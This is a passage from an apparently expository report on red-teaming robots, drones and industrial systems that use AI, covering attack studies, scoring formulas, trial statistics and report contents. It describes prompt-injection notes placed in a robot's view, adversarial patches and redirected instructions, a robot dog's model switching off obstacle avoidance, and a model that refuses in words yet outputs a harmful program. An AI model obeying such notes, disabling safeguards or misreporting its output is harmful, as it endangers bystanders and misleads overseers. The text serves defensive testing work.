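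Across 20 malicious notes, the attack worked 27.0% of the time on GPT-4o and 29.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 5.0% on Qwen3-VL-32B. A friendly but irrelevant note never produced the attacker's result. The paper calls all three models frontier models, but they date from 2024 or 2025. The 5,670 trials were 567 different cases, each repeated ten times at the models' least random setting, so they provide less evidence than the total suggests.

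The averages combine notes with very different success rates. Notes that looked like generic labels never worked, while those that claimed to come from an operator or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the real operator had phrased the task. Surprisingly, both models were easier to mislead when the operator spelled out the full sorting rule, apparently because this gave the note a rule to replace.

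In 99.9% of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The model had read the words correctly but given them too much authority. This failure differs from a detector missing a sign because of a printed pattern, and more accurate perception won't fix it. Covering all text before the model saw the image stopped every attack, but a robot that must read shelf labels or medicine bottles can't use that defence. Telling the models to ignore text in the scene cut the success rate to 6.7% for GPT-4o, 0.3% for Gemini and zero for Qwen.

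### Models that output robot actions

Vision-language-action models can be attacked through both altered images and altered words. *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) tested adversarial patches in digital and physical settings, and later work has varied the attacker's access.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) gives a more controlled comparison of access levels than RoboPAIR because it keeps the target model and tasks the same. The target was OpenVLA, an openly available model, tested on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot-arm tasks. When the attacker had full knowledge of the model, the patch made every task fail. When the attacker had only black-box access, the patch caused failure in 86.0% of trials in one patch setting and 79.3% in the other.

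OpenVLA also failed 23.5% of the time with no patch and 39.5% with a harmless one. The harmless patch is the right baseline for the attack, since some of the failures come from putting any unfamiliar object in view. The researchers also used a printed patch to drive a real Franka arm to a chosen action and hold it there. The arm resumed its task when they removed the patch, and the effect returned when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the behaviour, at least in the task shown.

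*Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that a surface pattern designed in simulation still disrupted a real two-armed robot on five tasks when it was put on a 3D-printed ball with a radius of 3 cm.

In *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues (2026) changed only the robot's instruction. The altered text had to read like the original command, could not mention the attacker's goal, and might differ by no more than a misspelling. The attack counted as successful only if the robot completed the attacker's task and failed its original one. It succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of nine model designs, in experiments that included simulation and hardware. However, the attacker had generous access and could test candidate instructions beforehand on the same model in the task environment.

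The paper also explains why a test on recorded images isn't enough. Let εₖ be the difference between the robot's action at step k and the action that would serve the attacker's goal in the same situation. After K steps, the robot's distance from a run that reaches that goal is at most

L(αᴷ⁻¹ε₀ + αᴷ⁻²ε₁ + … + εₖ₋₁), where the last term is the error at step K − 1

L measures how strongly an action error shifts the next state, and α measures how much an existing difference can grow in one step. If α is 1.1 and there are 20 steps, an error in the first step counts about six times as much as one in the last. The attacker can guarantee success by keeping the weighted sum of the errors small enough. But each error depends on the situation the robot's earlier actions have led to, and a recording of a normal run doesn't contain those situations.

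### Following the attack to the motors

A successful attack on the model may not move the machine. The plan may call a function the robot doesn't have, the software may reject the plan, or a motor limit may stop it. *Physical AI* (2026), a review by Shanghai AI Laboratory, therefore recommends testing complete paths from attack to action. These tests should show whether the machine detects suspicious input, keeps to its authorized goal, rejects unauthorized commands and prevents a bad decision from causing unacceptable motion.

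The review separates the action the model proposes, the command the machine accepts and applies, and the resulting physical state. An evaluator should record all three, because one can be safe when a later one is harmful, or the reverse. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports that a model may refuse a request in words and still output the harmful program. A test that scored only the written reply would count this as a safe result.

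The kitchen simulation in *When Prompts Control Robots* shows one way to keep these records. It counts the harmful actions the model attempted separately from those the simulator carried out. If the first count is much larger, the execution software is providing protection, perhaps by accident. The paper also checks the outcome against the simulator's own data rather than the planning system's report of whether it finished, because the same attack could make that report wrong.

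Independent physical limits are the last stage of the path. They include caps on speed and force, brakes, and a separate controller that can refuse a command. The off-road vehicle in the earlier stopping-distance example needs 15 metres to stop from 10 metres per second. If the model orders that speed near people but a separate controller holds the vehicle to 2 metres per second, the distance is

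2 × 0.5 + 2² / (2 × 5) = 1.4 metres

The model has still failed, but the people have much better protection.

The language model must not be able to change the limit on an attack's effect. Robey and colleagues found that the robot dog's language model could use a valid command to switch off the separate obstacle-avoidance system, after which the dog would walk into whatever was in front of it. An evaluator should therefore check whether any function the model can call changes a protective setting.

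*Physical AI* also warns that stopping can be dangerous. A humanoid that loses motor power may fall, and an arm may drop its load. Even a safe stop helps an attacker whose goal is delay. An attacker who keeps triggering the speed cap will cause no collisions but could score well on SABER's measure of average speed by slowing the machine.

### The plan, the command or the motion

With an object detector, "the AI and the data that reach it" is a fairly clear boundary for a red team. A language planner has authority over other components, so the team can change those components without touching them. An evaluator could draw the effect limit in any of three places:

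| Limit drawn at | The team may | The team may not | What the test can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | Influence the model so that it makes a bad plan | Use the plan to change the settings of downstream components | How easily words or images mislead the model |
| The command | Get the model to issue any command it is able to issue | Forge or edit commands after they leave the model | Whether the model has too much authority, and whether other software rejects unsafe commands |
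| The motion | Send bad commands itself | Tamper with the physical limits | Whether those limits work regardless of who sent the command |

Limiting the attack's effect to the plan suits comparisons between models when resources are limited, and the evaluator can enforce this limit by never executing the plan. The limit doesn't fit a vision-language-action model, which has no separate plan. For a model that writes code, the rule should treat the program as a plan until the robot runs it.

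The limit at the command is closest to SABER's rule, because the harm must pass through the AI. The wording would cause trouble in the robot dog case, where a team that prompts the model to switch off obstacle avoidance has manipulated only the AI, but the model has then disabled a downstream safeguard. The attack should probably count, since an outsider could do the same and there is a simple fix, which is to remove the model's access to that function. A limit at the plan would exclude this attack and leave the weakness undiscovered.

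A team with access to the motion commands does not need to fool the model. It can send an unsafe speed command directly, with a dummy in the vehicle's path, and see whether the separate controller intervenes. This saves time and gives a clear result about the limits, but it does not measure how often an attacker could get the model to issue that command.

If the model can change the limits, multiplying its failure rate by theirs doesn't give the success rate of an attack on the whole system, because the attacker can get the model to switch the limits off first. Some test runs therefore have to cover the whole path from the attacker's words to the machine's movement, with the model able to use every function it will have in service.

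## How should results be scored and reported?

DARPA plans to score SABER's red team with a single number that combines the damage an attack does with the time and money it takes. This makes the team's progress easy to follow between experiments, but very different attacks can get the same score, and an attack can score the same as no attack. Readers therefore also need the measurements behind the score and the test conditions.

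### DARPA's formula

In its announcement, DARPA calls the score ARTE, short for AI Red Team Effectiveness, and defines it as

ARTE = 1 / (θP·P + θT·T + θC·C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and an attack slows it to 14 km/h, P is 0.7. T and C are the time and cost of creating and delivering the attack, each rescaled to between 0 and 1. The three θs are weights that add up to one. The red team scores higher by doing more damage, working faster or spending less.

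The announcement gives no values for the weights. This table uses invented ones, 0.5 for performance and 0.25 each for time and cost:

| Attack | P | T | C | Weighted sum | ARTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and cheap | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.35 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Severe and expensive | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Complete stop at maximum time and cost | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 2.0 |
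| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 + 0 + 0 = 0.5 | 2.0 |

DARPA wants the metric to bring out a range of workable trade-offs instead of one best attack, so some ties are intentional. A team with a tight deadline may well prefer the mild attack to the severe one. The tie with doing nothing is harder to defend. Doing nothing always scores 1/θP, and an attack beats that only if

θT·T + θC·C < θP·(1 − P)

The weighted time and cost must be smaller than the weighted loss of performance. Anyone who publishes an ARTE score should also report 1/θP, the score an idle team would get, because a score of 1.9 means little to a reader who doesn't know that doing nothing would have scored 2.0.

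The ranking also depends on the weights. With weights of 0.8 for performance and 0.1 each for time and cost, doing nothing scores 1.25, the mild attack 1.61 and the severe attack 2.63. DARPA may change the weights between the ground and drone exercises, so scores from the two may not be comparable.

DARPA expects the score to rise by 10%, 20% and finally 40% above the first experiment in each series. From a baseline of 2.0, a 40% rise means a score of 2.8 and a weighted sum of about 0.36. A team that started with the severe attack could reach that score by cutting the weighted time and cost by 41%, without slowing the vehicle any further. Readers could not tell from a headline such as "40% more effective" whether the vehicle had become any slower.

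The score also depends on the scales for time and cost, which DARPA will set after the baseline experiments. Suppose a T of 0.4 stands for four days out of a maximum of ten. If the testers later raised the maximum to 20 days, T would fall to 0.2 and the mild attack's score would rise from 2.0 to 2.2, so the same attack would now meet the 10% target. The testers therefore need to publish the scales and keep them fixed during a series.

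DARPA defines T as the time to generate and deliver the attack effect, but it is also unclear whether this includes the time spent getting into the system. A team that receives the model's weights from the organisers would probably have a lower T than one that must steal them, so scores from granted and earned access shouldn't be averaged together.

### Two oddities in the slides

In its slides for bidders, DARPA defines the performance ratio as P = N/B, where B is the system's performance without an attack and N is its performance with one. But for the drone exercise, the slides list the mission success rate as B and the mission failure rate as N. Suppose drones fail 10% of their missions without an attack, so B is 0.9. The table uses invented failure rates to compare the slides' version of P with the announcement's version, which uses the same performance measure for both N and B.

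| Missions failed under attack | P with the slide's labels | P with success rates in both places |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (the attack has no effect) | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| 35% | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 1.00 | 0.11 |

With the slide's labels, the red team would get its best P for achieving nothing. If more than 90% of missions failed, P would also exceed one, which the announcement doesn't allow. The labels are probably a mistake. The column with the failure rate seems to list the red team's goals, since its entry for the ground exercise is to minimize average speed. An evaluator should use the success rate for both N and B.

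Even the correct ratio can exceed one by chance. In Sahu and colleagues' simulations, one driving agent did better under some attacks than without them. If testers cap such results at one, they keep the random variation that looks like damage and discard the variation that looks like improvement. For example, if an attack has no effect and P is 0.9 in half the runs and 1.1 in the other half, the average is 1.0 without the cap and 0.95 with it. It is better to average the raw results and report any value above one unchanged.

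On the same slide, DARPA also shortens ARTE to R and, oddly, calls 1/R a "proxy measure for operational security risk". R rises as the red team does better, so 1/R falls. If the team improved its score from 2.0 to 2.8, 1/R would drop from 0.50 to 0.36, and a reader who took 1/R for a measure of risk would think the system had become safer.

DARPA may intend a low 1/R to mean a high risk, in which case "resilience" would be a better name. But neither R nor 1/R measures risk well. According to the announcement, the metric mainly reflects the performance of the government team that carries out the attacks. Better attack tools would raise R even if the vehicle stayed the same, and the formula doesn't include the probability of an attack. A risk estimate needs that probability, the difficulty of getting the same access, and the harm in physical units such as lost missions or hours of delay.

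### What a few runs can show

SABER's week-long experiments may leave time for only a few runs. If an attack has a true success rate of p, the chance that it fails in all of n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs, all unsuccessful | Highest plausible success rate |
|---|---|
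| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

An attack that fails 30 times in a row could still have a true success rate of almost 10%. For larger samples with no successes, the highest plausible rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. In the simulations where printed patterns never made a car run a stop sign, each attack had ten runs per speed, so its true success rate at any one speed could have been as high as 26%. Similarly, an attack that succeeds in all 30 runs could have a true success rate as low as about 90%.

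These limits assume that the runs are independent and done under the conditions that matter. Thirty passes in front of the same board in the same afternoon light are closer to one trial than to 30, and they don't show what would happen at dusk. A report should give the number of different boards, places and lighting conditions as well as the number of runs.

More test runs do little to reveal a hidden backdoor. A compromised model can pass 1,000 runs if none of them includes the trigger. The National Academies committee considers testing for every possible trigger intractable. It suggests that testers simulate a backdoor attack that makes the model fail, then check whether the monitoring software detects the failure. This measures the monitor, so the report shouldn't present the result as evidence that the model has no backdoor.

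Ordinary failures make the statistics harder because testers have to compare two failure rates. Suppose 2 of 20 drone missions (10%) fail without an attack and 7 of 20 (35%) fail with one. If the attack had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this wide about 13% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Testers would need about 43 missions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level.

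### Comparing attacks with and without the limit

The following design is the author's proposal, not an established standard, and its results are invented. The red team gets the same access with and without an AI-only effect limit, to measure what the limit excludes. In this example, the access is a login to a drone's onboard network.

| Condition | What the team may alter | Missions failed |
|---|---|---|
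| No attack | Nothing | 10% |
| AI-only attack | The AI components and the data that reach them | 35% |
| Unrestricted attack | Anything it can reach with the login | 90% |

The testers group the missions into matched sets with the same route, target, software and time of day, and randomize the order within each set. The team prepares both attacks before the first flight, so that what it learns during the flights doesn't favour one of them. Nobody tells the drone's operators which mission is which. After each flight, the testers restore the software and check that nothing from the last attack remains.

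Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | Difference | What it supports | What it doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only attack and no attack | 25 points | An intruder with this login can make missions fail through the AI | Whether a drone without a trained model would be safer |
| Unrestricted attack and no attack | 80 points | An intruder with this login is very dangerous | Whether the AI contributes to the danger |
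| Unrestricted and AI-only attacks | 55 points | An AI-only test misses most of the harm this login allows | How much a better image model would help |

The 80 points do not necessarily divide into 25 caused by the AI and 55 caused by everything else. If the unrestricted team cut the power to the motors on every mission, the failure rate would be 90% even with a perfect image model. If the team attacked the AI on some missions and the motors on others, the two kinds of harm would overlap, because it could have switched to the motors whenever its attack on the AI failed. The testers should record what the team altered on every mission.

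The unrestricted team may do everything the AI-only team may do, so if it causes fewer failures, the likely reasons are chance, too little time or a poor choice of targets. If both teams have a 35% failure rate, the unrestricted team found no better target than the AI, which would be a strong reason to improve the AI first. The comparison would also test whether the National Academies' general judgement about traditional threats holds for a particular machine.

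Matching also gets more information out of a small number of missions. In the earlier result, the drone failed 2 of 20 missions without an attack and 7 of 20 with the AI-only attack. Suppose the two routes it failed without an attack were among the seven it failed under attack. The attack then changed the outcome on five routes, each time for the worse. If the attack had no effect, five changes would all go in the same direction only about 6% of the time (one in 16). This is still not conclusive, but it is stronger evidence than the unmatched comparison, where the figure was 13%.

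The unrestricted condition needs fewer flights because its effect is large. If 9 of 10 unrestricted missions failed, against 2 of 20 without an attack, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The owner could include this condition in only half of the matched sets, which would also limit the number of wrecked drones. If even ten flights are too dangerous, the team could attack a virtual copy, but then the comparison would also reflect any difference between the copy and the real drone.

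Poisoning is harder to fit into a random order of flights, because its effect lasts until someone reinstalls a clean model. The owner could train one model on clean data and another on poisoned data by the same procedure, and the testers would load one of the two before each mission. Ideally, the owner would train several models of each kind, since two models can differ even when trained on the same data.

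### What a report must state

The next table shows a completed report for the invented drone test. The last column gives the closest entry from the list of report contents in the Department of War's February 2026 cyber testing manual.

| What to state | Example | Closest entry in the manual |
|---|---|---|
| Access routes | The team could use any route and used the onboard network | Adversarial techniques and activities |
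| Earned access | None after ten days of trying | Access attained |
| Granted access | A network login from day 11 | Use of white cards |
| Effect limit | AI-only missions: camera frames and the image model, but not the planner, controller or radio | Limitations or constraints |
| Point of manipulation | AI-only missions: frames travelling from the camera to the image model | Adversarial techniques and activities |
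| Point of measurement | Failed missions, with the image model's errors recorded separately | Mission effects |
| Trials | Failures in 2 of 20 missions with no attack, 7 of 20 with the AI-only attack and 9 of 10 with the unrestricted attack | No specific entry |
| Defences running | Position cross-check switched on; operators knew that some missions would include attacks | Existing defences, detections and responses |
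| Version tested | Image model retrained three days earlier and compressed for the drone's computer | Versions and configuration as tested |

White cards, a form of granted access, are notices from an exercise's organisers telling participants to treat an event, such as the theft of a password, as having happened. The manual asks testers to report the cards' use and impact.

The effect limit needs more detail than the label "AI-only" because people disagree about what counts as AI. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) focuses on machine learning and treats programs with hand-written rules as ordinary software for testing. DARPA's slides seem to count a ground vehicle's planners as AI, though these may have no trained parts. Two teams could therefore follow the same "AI-only" rule and attack different components.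 Listing the components the team could and couldn't alter avoids this problem.

The report should give the attack's effect on the mission even if the test mainly concerns the model. The US think tank CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of a module or system may not correlate directly with its operational performance. The model's errors are still worth recording because they help explain why an attack failed. If a drone completed its mission even though its image model was wrong in 80% of frames, something downstream of the model protected it, whereas if the model was rarely wrong, the attack failed earlier.

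Entries about defences should report false alarms. Suppose a detector raises an alarm during every attack but also wrongly flags 0.5% of normal readings. At one reading every ten seconds, that is about 43 false alarms a day, and operators may start to ignore them. Testers can count these alarms and see how operators respond during the missions without an attack.

### How current defence guidance compares

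The Department of War's manual covers access, defences and mission effects quite well, but its list of report contents omits the number of trials. The manual does have testers report whether they measured, observed, anticipated or estimated an effect. That distinction is useful when a team proves that it could have disabled a motor but stops before doing so.

The manual's approach to scope is almost the opposite of SABER's. A test plan must define how far the team may move freely within the system, with stated exceptions for safety, legal, regulatory or other authoritative constraints. An AI-only effect limit would have to count as one of these constraints. Before the test, a review checks the rules of engagement, including lists of approved targets and parts the team must not attack. An owner could write the effect limit into those lists, component by component.

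Owners also may not leave a component out of the scope because they know it will fail, and the team may not change the plan for that reason. Otherwise, an owner who knows that the motor controller is insecure could present an AI-only test as a full assessment. If the team departs from the plan during the test, it must record the new conditions and its reasons.

For AI components, the 2026 manual lists poisoning of training data and model parameters, altered analytics and model extraction. That entry doesn't name adversarial patches, though "other attacks" would cover them. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), which already required tests of evasion, is clearer on this point. The two manuals work best together, since the 2026 manual gives more detail on what reports contain and the 2024 manual has more detailed rules for testing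 models.

The 2024 manual allows tests of the model alone as well as tests of the whole system. Test plans must state when and how often the model is trained, and whether training continues during the test. Testers must also consider how compressing or converting the model for different hardware affects it. A red-team report should include these details too, because an attack result may not apply to the model's next version. But the manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, so it largely doesn't cover a robot that uses a language model as its planner.

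In its AI guidebook, the Department of Defense says that results from particular tests are hard to generalize because models can react strongly to small changes in input, their outputs depend on the training data in complicated ways, and developers often change the system quickly. So if a red team's 20 attacks on a model fail, that is weak evidence about the model after retraining. After each retraining, the testers could repeat a small fixed set of attacks and run a full exercise only if the results change.

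The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) addresses systems that work with few or no human operators. A report on such a system should state whether anyone was supervising it and could have stopped the attack, because a result from a supervised drone may not apply when the same drone flies unsupervised.

### Factories, power grids and waterworks

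Operational technology, the industrial counterpart of the military systems above, consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. The main recent guidance on AI in this field is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA published with partners from the US and six other countries. Its advice is mainly about how to introduce and supervise AI safely, but some of it affects how an owner should test.

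CISA recommends starting on equipment built for testing, where simple tests can be repeated quickly. Operators can then move to more realistic non-production systems, including hardware in the loop, where real devices are connected to a simulated process. They should test the AI in production only after sufficient testing on those systems. This order suits an attack on a waterworks much better than SABER's field exercises would, because a successful attack could affect the public supply.

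A report should state which of these stages produced each result. A virtual controller is fast and safe, but CISA recommends it for tests that don't need to model physical effects. If a red team makes a virtual controller open a valve, it has shown that a false command gets through. The team needs a physical rig or a good simulation to find out whether a tank would overflow, because that depends on the pumps, pipes and response time.

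CISA also tells operators to set thresholds at which the plant returns to a system without AI, which complicates scoring. Suppose an attack makes a model's output so erratic that the plant switches to manual control after two minutes. The safeguard has worked, but the attacker has taken the AI out of service and given the operators more work. The report should give the time until the switch, any physical harm before it, and the burden of running without the AI.

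CISA's example of a predictive-maintenance model includes red-teaming. The model recommends when to take equipment out of service and can only read the plant's data, so an attack on it affects the equipment through the people who follow its advice. The number of false predictions would measure the attack's effect on the component, while missed repairs and unnecessary shutdowns would show its effect on the plant. A realistic test therefore needs maintenance staff who decide whether to believe the model.

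CISA asks operators to log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and its maintenance example includes timestamps. With these logs, a red team could trace an altered sensor reading to a wrong recommendation and then to a staff decision. CISA's section on testing gives no scoring formula, minimum number of trials or format for reporting attacks. CISA notes that current international AI standards mostly suit office and business computing. An industrial owner could use the table of report contents above and replace failed missions with a measure that matters to the plant, such as litres of unsafe water or hours without power.
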